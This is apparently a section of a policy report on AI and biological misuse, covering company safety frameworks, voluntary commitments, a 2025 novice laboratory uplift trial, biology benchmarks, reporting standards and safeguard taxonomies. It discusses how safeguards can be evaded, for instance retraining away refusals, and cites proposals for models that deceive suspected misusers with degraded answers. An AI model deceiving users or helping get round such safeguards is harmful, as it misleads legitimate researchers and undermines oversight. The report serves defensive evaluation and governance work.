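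The companies' thresholds differ less than what they commit to do when a model reaches one. OpenAI commits to release a model only if its safeguards are sufficient, but decides for itself whether they are. Anthropic names specific protections, including classifiers (separate models that check requests and answers), exemptions for trusted users, red teaming, payments to people who find flaws, and security for the model's weights. An outsider could check whether these exist. Anthropic does not promise to withhold a model if they prove inadequate, but says it remains free to do so.

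OpenAI and Anthropic now both keep their voluntary policies separate from the documents they write for regulators. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the vocabulary of the EU's Code of Practice, with sections on systemic risk, risk tiers and external reporting of incidents. Anthropic deals with California's SB 53 in separate compliance documents. This separation lets a company promise more than the law requires and later weaken those promises without breaking any law.

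### Thresholds that companies moved or dropped

Anthropic has already changed what happens at its upper threshold. In March 2025, it added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes, and said crossing it would require safeguards beyond its existing third level, ASL-3. In the May 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic intended the safeguards required at each threshold to reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

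The February 2026 rewrite ended that arrangement by splitting Anthropic's policy into plans that the company will carry out whatever competitors do and recommendations for the whole industry. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company still commits to at least ASL-3 protections at its chemical and biological thresholds. For models that could help develop new weapons, the industry recommendation is much stricter, calling for security roughly at the fourth of five levels on a RAND scale, enough to make theft difficult even for well-resourced attackers. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own.

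The thresholds also changed. The 2025 thresholds also covered radiological and nuclear weapons, which the 2026 table leaves out. In May 2026, Anthropic revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern", according to its version log.

Anthropic attributes the rewrite to a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development. As a hypothetical example of when this argument holds, suppose 100 people a year try to misuse Larch's model and another 100 try to misuse Rowan's. Larch's safeguards stop 95 of the first group and Rowan's stop 80 of the second, so 25 people get help. If Larch withdraws its model and its 100 would-be attackers move to Rowan's, 40 of the 200 get help.

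But the total would also rise to 40 if Larch stayed in the market and weakened its safeguards to Rowan's level. The argument is therefore a reason not to pause alone, but not a reason to weaken safeguards. It also assumes that Rowan's model is as dangerous as Larch's. If only Larch's model could help someone develop a new weapon, withdrawing it would remove that danger until a competitor caught up.

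The timing suggests a less generous explanation. Anthropic gave up the stricter duty when it was closest to applying, having recently said that it could not confidently rule out such help to state programmes from Claude Opus 4.6. Both explanations may be partly true, and outsiders cannot tell them apart. Anthropic considers third-party governance of all frontier developers the best way to carry out its recommendations, with standards bodies and auditors reviewing safety arguments in the meantime.

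In 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion, a non-biological risk category, from its framework because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument entirely unpersuasive. He accepts that persuasion partly calls for a response from society, but does not think this relieves OpenAI of responsibility.

### Commitments made by biologists and DNA suppliers

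Scientists who design proteins with AI made their own commitments in March 2024. In *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments*, signatories including the Nobel laureates Frances Arnold and David Baker promised to evaluate the risks of their systems before release, report worrying research, and buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow the industry's screening practices.

The promise about DNA is the easiest to keep and to check, because a laboratory's purchase records would show where its orders went. But the signatories did not set up a body to check compliance. Epoch AI's census also shows little sign of the promised evaluations, having found risk-related tests for only about nine specialised models. This is weak evidence about the signatories, since the census does not match models to people who signed, and a designer may reasonably decide that a harmless tool needs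 no formal test.

DNA suppliers went further and agreed on one protocol. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium compare orders with a database of regulated pathogens, check their customers and keep records for at least eight years. The consortium has estimated that its members hold about 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. Because all members follow the same protocol, a customer or government can cite it in a contract or funding rule. The AI developers' frameworks cannot be used this way because each company has written its own.

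Voluntary practice produced the screening method and most of the expertise, but not full coverage. Fifteen years after the consortium began, hundreds of suppliers still gave no public sign of screening. Incomplete coverage matters because an attacker needs only one supplier that does not screen.

### The White House accord and the Paris Call

AI companies signed two further sets of promises in the autumn of 2026. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that President Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. The companies agreed to internal controls, internal and external audits, and scrutiny by their boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the terms binding. Basu (2026),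 in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as telling the companies to police themselves.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November, at a meeting hosted by President Macron. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere, Hugging Face, Sakana AI, Synthesia, Domyn and Black Forest Labs). Four civil society groups also signed. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI, without giving a reason.

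*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the call, although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussions. Only OpenAI and Anthropic appear on both the White House and Paris lists.

The most useful promise for biology in the Paris text is to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, supported by "common technical standards" and focused particularly on misuse in areas that include CBRN. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository, which could hold red-teaming protocols and test results. If they do, a standards committee will have much better material than the separate company reports available now.

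The text leaves out most of what would make these promises enforceable. It sets no deadline and no common risk limit, and names no standards body to do the work. The French safety group CeSIA said it lacked effective means of enforcement. Developers support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", so each can argue that a given model does not need it.

The Call also has gaps specific to biology. It covers only frontier models, so it does not apply to most biological design tools or to any DNA supplier. Its clause on sharing information lists cyber incidents and failures to control AI but not biological misuse, which would have to count as one of the "other material precursor signals of serious harm". The signatories also promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, but almost no such standards exist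 yet for biological misuse.

### Whether companies kept their promises

Publishing a framework was the simplest of the Seoul promises, and most of the large developers kept it. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists published policies from at least ten of the original 16 signatories, including Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, NAVER and G42. Not all published on time. xAI had only a draft ready for the Paris summit, then missed its own May 2025 deadline for the final version, which it published in August.

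Companies also keep some promises about testing, but Anthropic's first report on its own compliance, in October 2024, listed several lapses. The company had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, so they could have underestimated its abilities. In another area, Anthropic had not designed the tests to provide the safety buffer that its policy called for. The company judged that the lapses had created minimal risk at most.

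Few companies publish such a list, and Anthropic deserves credit for doing so. However, its remedies included relaxing the rules. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six, which it said would prevent rushed work, and acknowledged that it could not yet predict the buffer with confidence. These changes may have been sensible corrections to a badly designed rule, but an independent body would have been a better judge of that than the company that had broken it.

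Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 led to a more public dispute. Google made the model available weeks before publishing a safety document about it, and described the early version as experimental. In August, 60 UK parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it was honouring them. Nobody had the authority to decide who was right, and the commitments do not define when a release counts as a deployment or how soon a report must follow.

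The most systematic review, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), covers an earlier set of promises, which companies made in 2023. It scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was a little over half. For protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent and most companies scored zero. A company may do more than it discloses, particularly about security, so a low score leaves the public unable to tell whether it kept its promises.

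The record suggests that companies are good at publishing policies but less reliable at keeping commitments that take time, delay a product or expose a weakness. Even complete reports would not show that a model was safe, and reviewers disagree about how to grade them.

### What happened in other industries

Researchers have studied for decades whether voluntary programmes change what companies do. The US chemical industry created one called Responsible Care after the 1984 Bhopal disaster. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members and found no sign that joining sped up improvement. If anything, members improved more slowly. At the time, the programme had no outside audits and did not expel companies for poor performance, so a careless firm could join and benefit from the other members' good reputation.

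Results for certified management standards are somewhat better. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with Weak Swords*, found that US facilities certified to ISO 14001, the environmental management system standard, reduced their toxic emissions more than they would have without certification. An outside audit of a process can therefore change behaviour, even if the company chooses its own targets. ISO/IEC 42001 is also a management system standard.

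Who pays an auditor can greatly affect how honestly the auditor reports. In Gujarat, India, industrial plants used to choose and pay the firms that measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which some plants instead got a randomly assigned auditor who was paid from a central fund and whose readings were occasionally checked. These auditors reported far more honestly, and the plants then polluted less.

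US frontier developers have to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. If each developer picks and pays its own auditor, the audits may resemble those in Gujarat before the experiment. A shared fund that assigned auditors would be a cheap improvement, and the companies could set one up voluntarily.

Pollution is easier to measure than biological misuse, which limits the comparison between them. Inspectors can measure a factory's emissions, and researchers can compare emissions before and after certification. Biological misuse is rare and mostly hidden, so a programme could fail for years before anyone noticed, and a good safety record would be weak evidence that it worked.

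### Panjabi's objection that nobody has agreed on triggers

Panjabi thinks that voluntary safeguards fail because nobody has agreed in advance what evidence should lead to what action. His example is from 2023, when he was a White House biosecurity official and had to advise whether to alert the president that bird flu had infected a man in Cambodia and killed the man's daughter. His team had already agreed that the trigger would be sustained transmission between people. Officials checked surveillance data, found no unusual number of cases and did not escalate. The agreed trigger protected them from both overreacting and ignoring a real emergency.

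AI has no equivalent, in his view. The White House accord leaves companies to decide when a risk has become serious enough to act on. He proposes three triggers:

- Someone without advanced expertise uses AI to solve experimental problems that used to require expert judgement. The response is independent red teaming before models are released.
- Someone orders an AI-designed sequence of concern from a supplier, or runs it through an automated laboratory. The response is watermarking and tracing for biological design tools.
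- AI substantially reduces the hands-on experience needed for dangerous work. The response is wider screening by DNA suppliers, cloud laboratories and makers of benchtop synthesisers.

These are looser than Panjabi's bird flu example. Independent red teaming is one of the main ways to discover that a model can replace expert judgement, so it makes little sense to delay it until that discovery. Watermarks would also need to exist before anyone could recognise an order as AI-designed. His measures would work better as precautions taken now, with the triggers reserved for decisions such as withdrawing a model.

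Defenders of voluntary commitments reply that company frameworks already contain triggers, and that companies have acted on them. In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them. Two months later, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having High biological capability, also as a precaution, without definite evidence. In 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity and announced this the next morning. No law required any of these classifications.

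There may also be time to improve the system. Steph Guerra, who led a RAND report in August on preventing biological attacks, told Owens that most dangerous thresholds "have not yet been crossed" (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026).

The reply answers the claim that there are no triggers, but Panjabi also complains that nobody outside the companies has agreed to them. Each developer writes its own triggers, judges whether a model has met them and can change the response, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Two of Panjabi's three triggers also depend on events that a model developer may never see, such as an order to a DNA supplier. RAND's report likewise proposes nine measures that need government, scientists, public health bodies and companies to work together.

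Developers could answer part of the objection without legislation. They could file their biological thresholds and the matching responses with an outside body, such as CAISI or the EU's AI Office, and give several months' notice before weakening either. They could still tighten a threshold immediately, which would preserve most of the speed that makes voluntary commitments attractive.

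## Can a model's biological capability be measured well enough to standardise?

A shared threshold for frontier models needs a measurement that different testers can repeat with about the same result. The measurement also has to track real risk, so that a model with a higher score is more useful to someone planning harm. Software can score a multiple-choice test identically every time, but a high score may be weak evidence that the model could guide a beginner through an experiment.

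A standards committee can set a limit on a model's biological capability and compare developers against it if that capability can be measured well enough. Lacking such a measurement would weaken a standard for frontier models more than it would weaken general risk management standards, and it would strengthen the case for binding rules on DNA synthesis.

### Three kinds of test

The Frontier Model Forum sorts most biological safety tests of general-purpose models into benchmarks, red-team exercises and controlled studies.

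A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, usually marked by software. It is cheap to rerun on each new model, and two laboratories that follow the same instructions should get similar scores. Some benchmarks now give AI agents computer tasks, such as designing DNA fragments or programming a laboratory robot. Chan and colleagues report that agents beat the median human expert on both. But a benchmark tests the model alone, so it cannot show whether a beginner would understand the model's answer or notice a mistake in it.

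In a red-team exercise, experts question the model freely and try to draw out dangerous help. They can follow up a suspicious answer and find abilities that nobody had thought to test, but the result depends on who takes part and what they ask. When SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, three of its scientists talked with the model for about 22 hours and were impressed by its research planning. In one case, it proposed experiments that largely matched a real but still unpublished follow-up study. For GPT-6.2 Astra in November, OpenAI asked two specialists in pandemic science to try short, open-ended prompts. They found the model weak at thinking up novel threats, according to the data scientist Stephen Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Nobody can tell from these two exercises whether the newer model is more dangerous, because the experts, prompts and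 aims all differed.

A controlled study compares people who have a model with people who have only older tools. It is the only one of the three methods that measures uplift directly, but it is slow and expensive, and for safety it has to use harmless substitutes for the dangerous tasks.

Testers try to measure a model's ability before the developer adds safeguards, but refusals often affect the results anyway. On one SecureBio benchmark about human pathogens, GPT-5.4 refused 35 per cent of the questions and Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90 per cent. SecureBio can score only the questions a model answers, and these may not be typical of the rest. The simplest remedy is for developers to give testers a version trained without refusals, as OpenAI did with the later GPT-5.6 Sol.

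### The 2025 laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of uplift in a physical laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked in a well-equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The trial randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had the internet but no AI tools.

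Participants received safety training but no instruction in laboratory techniques. They were given a goal for each task and had to work out the method and choose the materials themselves. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. The team registered its main outcome in advance, so it could not pick a more striking one afterwards.

The five tasks modelled the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus common in gene therapy. To succeed on the main outcome, a participant had to complete three of them: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 participants with access to AI models did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent).

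Other results were more favourable to the models. In the cell task, 68.8 per cent of people with models succeeded, against 55.3 per cent of those with only the internet, and they finished about six days sooner. They also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that people with models succeeded on a typical task at 1.42 times the internet-only rate, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have lowered the success rate or more than doubled it.

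The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, paid for the trial. It is almost certainly the hands-on study that the Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* announced during its preparation. Each funder had one representative on the trial's advisory board, which authorised publication, but neither controlled the design. No laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models seems to have appeared since.

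### What a trial of this size could miss

The trial was too small for its headline result to show that AI does not help beginners in the laboratory, because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them.

Without a model, 5 novices succeeded and 71 did not. If a model doubled those odds to 10 to 71, the success rate would be 10 in 81, or 12.3 per cent. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size.

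| True effect of the models | Success rate | Extra successes per 1,000 novices | Chance that the trial would miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds doubled | 12.3% | 58 | 64% |
| Odds tripled | 17.4% | 109 | 27% |

A standard formula gives the number of people needed to do better. Let p₁ be the success rate without models (0.066) and p₂ the rate with them (0.123). For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, with a one-sided test that gives a false alarm 5 per cent of the time, each group needs

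n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

people. That comes to about 315 per group, or roughly four times as many as took part. An eight-week laboratory course for 630 beginners would be a serious undertaking for a government, let alone a small developer.

The trial also shows a problem with limits set in percentage points, such as the requirement that Larch, the invented developer, rule out a gain of more than 10 points. The comparison below applies that requirement to two results from the real trial, using approximate 95 per cent intervals.

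| Result | Internet only | With models | Largest gain compatible with the data | Within a 10-point limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | About 7 points | Yes |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | About 29 points | No |

The same models, used by the same people, pass on the core sequence and fail on the cell task. They pass on the core sequence mainly because it was so hard that almost nobody finished it. The starting success rate was 6.6 per cent, and it could have risen to about two and a half times that without exceeding the limit. A limit expressed as a ratio would be stricter for hard tasks, but it would require far more participants. Gupta and colleagues used a rule for Amazon that counts only statistically significant effects. Under that rule, the gain of nearly 14 points in the cell task would not have counted, because it narrowly missed significance (P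 = 0.059).

### Wrong advice and newer models

Observers disagreed about why the models had helped so little. Some attributed this to tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing laboratory work and find hard to put into words. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, which fits that explanation.

SecureBio and RAND re-examined the transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the DNA task. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) explains that the original analysis counted 56 people with models as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them (21 per cent) completed the task, so the bench work looked like the main obstacle. But many had also requested wrong materials and then used those instead. Only 29 people made their last attempt with the right materials and the right method, which raises the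 success rate to 41 per cent. That is an upper estimate, because some of the others might have failed at the bench anyway. Still, bad advice from the models clearly accounts for part of the low success rate.

Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect a new trial to find more uplift. That is a reasonable guess, but better advice does not necessarily lead to better results for beginners, and SecureBio has already taken a side. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), by SecureBio scientists, warns biosecurity professionals against relying on inexperience for protection.

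Computer-based tasks give clearer results, perhaps because manual skill matters less. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Chan et al., 2026) found that models multiplied novices' odds of success by 4.16 (interval 2.63 to 6.87) across eight sets of biology tasks. This odds ratio is easily mistaken for a ratio of success rates. Accuracy itself rose from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, roughly a 3.4-fold increase. The effect varied widely between tasks. The average score rose from 0.17 to 0.78 on a DNA design task, but on a set of long-form virology questions novices with models did no better than those without (0.53 against 0.58).

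Both trials tested novices, who may not be the users to worry about most. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that two of the five cases of possible misuse that Anthropic disclosed in September involved researchers who wanted help making dangerous viruses more capable. A trial with trained biologists would need different tasks, since they could already do most of what the novices found difficult.

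### Scores above the experts'

Benchmark results are much less ambiguous. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). A year later, almost no experts scored higher than GPT-5.5 in SecureBio's results.

| Benchmark | What it covers | GPT-5.5's score | Experts it outscored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical troubleshooting in virology | 52.0% | All |
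| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Common laboratory methods | 56.2% | All |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Work on pathogens of particular concern | 64.7% | All |
| World Class Bio | Knowledge that only a handful of specialists have | 53.2% | All but one, who answered two questions |

The marking is strict, so the scores look low for a model that beats every expert. On the virology test, for example, the model has to pick out every correct statement in a list. Experts often answered only some of the questions, so their scores are less certain than the model's. GPT-5.6 Sol later scored about 54 per cent on the virology test, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, and OpenAI has released stronger models since.

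Small changes in method can shift these scores more than a new generation of models does. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 per cent on an early version of the virology test that asked for one correct answer per question, which suggested no progress. When SecureBio asked both models to select every correct answer, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent. A standard that named the benchmark but not the answer format would let a developer report whichever result it preferred.

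Benchmarks also become less informative as models improve. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a method from educational testing that estimates how well each question separates strong candidates from weak ones. It finds that many tasks no longer separate current models, but a harder group still does, and that recent models have improved most on difficult tasks that may matter for real risks. A committee could use the same method to decide which questions to retire.

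Benchmarks were once most useful when a model scored low. If the model did worse than experts, its developer could reasonably argue that it was not yet dangerous and skip the expensive trials. That argument still works for many smaller models, but not for frontier models.

### From a score to a risk

A model can outscore every virologist on a benchmark, but novices with models of o3's generation completed the laboratory sequence no more often than novices without them. SecureBio makes the best-known tests, yet its own *2025 in Review* calls the link between benchmark results and real-world risk an open question.

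Turner (2026), *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, introduces a review of the field that is mostly about what evaluations of AI models' biological capability measure and how far that is from an estimate of real-world risk. A benchmark question comes with the problem already defined, whereas someone working in a lab first has to notice that something has gone wrong. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* similarly notes that existing tests tend to use charts and pictures that scientists selected for publication, which are tidier than everyday results. OpenAI has therefore built a benchmark of 100 routine tasks with raw experimental data. Even a perfect test of laboratory skill would not measure whether someone has the necessary money and materials, can keep the work secret, or wants to do harm.

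Newer tests are closer to real work but still don't establish which results should cause concern. OpenAI had GPT-6.2 Astra carry out several weeks' worth of simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms, including recovering from its own mistakes. Turner quotes the company as saying it has no threshold yet for concerning uplift on this test.

The most direct attempt to convert uplift into risk has been to ask forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that they judged a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat of the 2025 trial found fivefold uplift. A risk-based threshold needs this kind of conversion, but this one rests on opinion about an event with very little history. The forecasters had also expected 12 per cent of novices to finish the trial's core tasks without models and 27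 per cent with them, but the actual figures were 6.6 and 5.2 per cent.

### STREAM

Outsiders could judge all of these tests better if developers described them properly. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for describing chemical and biological benchmarks in model reports, the documents that developers publish with new models. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups and was developed in consultation with 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies.

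| Group | What the report should give |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The danger the test relates to, the results that would rule it in or out, and a sample question with an answer |
| Construction and marking | The number and type of questions, the origin of the marking rules, and who or what marked the answers |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards in force, and the techniques for getting the best performance from the model |
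| Performance | Typical or best scores, the uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | How human experts scored and how testers recruited them, or another comparison and the reason for using it |
| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, what evidence would overturn it, forecasts for the near future, the time allowed for studying results before release, and any notable disagreements |

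STREAM also works as a score sheet, on which a scorer marks each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. Partial credit requires a stated minimum of detail, and full credit requires most of a longer list of details. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated marking, so about 23 apply to any one benchmark. A developer that considers a detail too dangerous to publish can still get credit by showing it to an independent body, such as an AI safety institute, and publishing that body's statement.

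*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) scored three model reports published in spring 2025, before STREAM existed. OpenAI's o3 report at least partially satisfied 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one benchmark but only 8 of 22 for another. The best result was 11 of 23 in Anthropic's Claude 4 report and 5 of 19 in Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro report. These were among the most detailed reports available at the time.

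Developers could improve their reports a lot by copying one another. For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one of the three reports complied partially or fully. Google, for example, gave the uncertainty of its virology scores but no human baseline, while the other two developers gave a baseline but not the uncertainty. Adding expert scores to Google's results shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of six tests and may have matched them on the other three.

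No report satisfied the other seven criteria. None gave a sample question or fully described how testers got the best performance from the model. More seriously, none specified what evidence would prove its conclusion wrong, so a developer could call a model safe enough whatever the score.

The scoring involves judgement, and all three scorers helped to write STREAM. As precautions, two people scored most benchmarks separately, the group settled disagreements, and the companies could object before publication. A larger limitation is that STREAM grades the description of a test, not the test itself. A developer could get full marks for a careful account of a benchmark that every model now passes. STREAM also does not score red-team exercises or human trials, although an appendix offers preliminary advice on the latter.

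### What to publish and what to share privately

Full reporting can create a hazard by pointing criminals towards a weakness or a promising idea. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* sorts the contents of a report by who should see them.

- The public should get the research question, the general method, the participants' backgrounds, the main findings and the study's limitations, along with full results on public benchmarks.
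- Trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and known researchers, should also get detailed threat models, in-depth methods and a fuller interpretation of the results.
- Only those responsible for dealing with the risk should see specific weaknesses in a model, private test sets and the data used to improve its biology. This group may include the relevant government agencies.

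STREAM and the tiers are mostly compatible. Both call for a sample question, with anything hazardous removed. They conflict over elicitation. STREAM calls for the report to describe it, while the Forum would mostly keep that information within trusted networks. The Forum notes that many experts favour publishing it, and suggests that a developer could at least disclose how many hours it spent on elicitation. A standard could settle this with a mechanism already in STREAM, a statement from an independent body that has seen the details.

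The Forum also lets the tier depend on the result. Some of the experts it consulted want more openness when a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, because outsiders need to check that claim and the details are less likely to be hazardous. When a model crosses a threshold, the developer might publish little more than the overall risk level. This is sensible for security, but the public would then know least about the most dangerous models, so independent review would matter most for them.

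### The Commission's evaluation contract

The European Commission's AI Office will soon have its own tests to run. Under a contract that the FAR.AI consortium won, SecureBio will spend three years fitting established tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test, into the Commission's assessment system and writing new tests for threats that existing ones miss. It will also check the quality of tests, measure how human experts perform on them, and build the software to run the tests consistently.

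The work on human baselines may be the most valuable for a standard, because an expert score is of little use unless testers choose the experts and set the conditions the same way each time. The Virology Capabilities Test will be less useful for the newest models, which already outscore the experts, so judging them will depend largely on the new tests.

The same few organisations produce most of the work in this field. The Frontier Model Forum, through its AI Safety Fund, helped to fund both the Virology Capabilities Test and a bacterial benchmark from Nemesys Insights. Nemesys also worked with Amazon on its uplift study and belongs to the Commission's consortium. Few others have the expertise, and nothing suggests that the tests are lenient. But a standards committee should ask specialists who did not build the tests to examine them, and the AI Office should publish how it manages these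 overlapping roles.

### Which parts are ready for a standard

Reporting is ready to be standardised now. STREAM gives a committee a tested text with sample entries and a scoring method, and the Forum's tiers deal with much of the sensitive material. Neither requires agreement on how dangerous a model is. The main addition would be criteria for human trials, which should include the number of participants and the smallest effect the trial could reliably detect. Hong and colleagues reported both for the 2025 trial.

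The method for running a benchmark is nearly ready to standardise. A technical specification could fix the answer format, the tools available to the model, the number of attempts, how refusals are treated and how testers recruit experts. It should not fix the questions, because they will become too easy for newer models and some will leak into training data. The specification could follow NIST's monthly test for DNA suppliers, which keeps the same pass rule but uses new sequences each time.

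Human trials are only partly ready to be standardised. A standard could already require random allocation, a registered outcome, markers who do not know which group they are marking, and enough participants to rule out a worrying effect. The choice of tasks is much harder to settle, since the core sequence and the cell task led to opposite verdicts. The choice between novices and trained biologists is also much harder. Red-team exercises are the least suitable for a fixed method. A committee could specify the team's qualifications, hours and access, but prescribing the team's steps would remove the main advantage of these exercises.

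No one can yet justify a particular threshold for deciding whether a model is safe to release. Benchmark scores have no known relation to harm, and the only large laboratory trial used models that are more than a year old and could easily have missed a doubling of novices' odds of success. A committee could still set a provisional score that triggers more expensive testing, for example by requiring a human trial of any model that matches the median expert on a current benchmark. Setting that score too low would waste money on unnecessary trials, but this is a much smaller mistake than clearing a dangerous model.

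## Can safeguards be tested against a common measure?

Because frontier models now outscore nearly all experts on biology benchmarks, their developers have to argue that safeguards will stop people from misusing the models. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* compared the evidence that four developers had published for this claim. OpenAI and especially Anthropic gave decent evidence that their safeguards were hard to get past. Google DeepMind gave almost none, and xAI mentioned "filters" without explaining what they were.

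Governments have no agreed way to check such claims either. According to SecureBio's *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment*, the US restrictions that led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable model in June 2026 arose from fears that users could get around the model's safeguards, and officials reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from using it. Their concern was cyberattacks, but a dispute over biology could unfold the same way. Without a common measure, neither officials nor developers can point to a test that a model has passed or failed.

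A standard for frontier models would have to match safeguards to capabilities, which is possible only if testers can grade the safeguards. If they cannot, each developer has to judge its own safeguards, and the case for relying on DNA synthesis screening becomes stronger.

### Kinds of safeguard

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) sorts safeguards by what they do. The table below follows it closely and adds what happens when a developer publishes the model's weights.

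| Function | Example | Main weakness | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit what the model knows | Leave hazardous texts out of the training data | Vaccine researchers may need the same knowledge | Remains, but users can retrain the model |
| Train the model to refuse | Reward it for declining dangerous requests | The knowledge is still in the model | Users can train it away |
| Filter inputs and outputs | Use a separate classifier to block requests or answers | Blocks some legitimate questions | Works only on services whose operators add a filter |
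| Control access | Check users' identities, or release the model in stages | Identity does not reveal intent | Lost |
| Monitor use | Look for suspicious patterns over time and ban accounts | Intrudes on privacy and may flag honest research | Lost |

The Forum also lists experimental ideas, two of which involve deceiving the user. A developer could train a model on false instructions for dangerous procedures, or quietly make its answers worse when someone seems to be misusing it. The Forum warns that both could mislead legitimate researchers. In a laboratory, following a wrong answer could cause the kind of accident that biosafety rules are meant to prevent.

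Developers usually combine several safeguards in the hope that one will work where another fails. This helps much less if the safeguards have the same gaps. For example, a filter and a refusal-trained model may both miss a topic if their developer built them from the same list of dangerous subjects. A standard would therefore have to require testing the safeguards together as well as separately. The Forum does not recommend a best combination, because researchers are still working out how to measure resistance to attack.

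### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, published in June 2026, is the most direct attempt at a common measure. It makes seven recommendations under four principles.

| Principle | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Make companies' results comparable | 1. Report results on shared benchmarks by type of biological risk, along with the share of harmless questions refused. 2. Report in a standard way how easily people can get past the safeguards, and how the model performs when they do. |
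| Take account of how people reach the model | 3. Report whether safeguards are adequate for each main way of offering the model, not once per model. |
| Expect safeguards to change | 4. Specify how safeguards must strengthen as uplift increases within a capability tier. 5. Report how the company reassesses and updates safeguards after new findings. |
| Preserve legitimate science | 6. Introduce trusted access for vetted researchers as models become more capable. 7. Add other oversight wherever trusted access relaxes the model's restrictions. |

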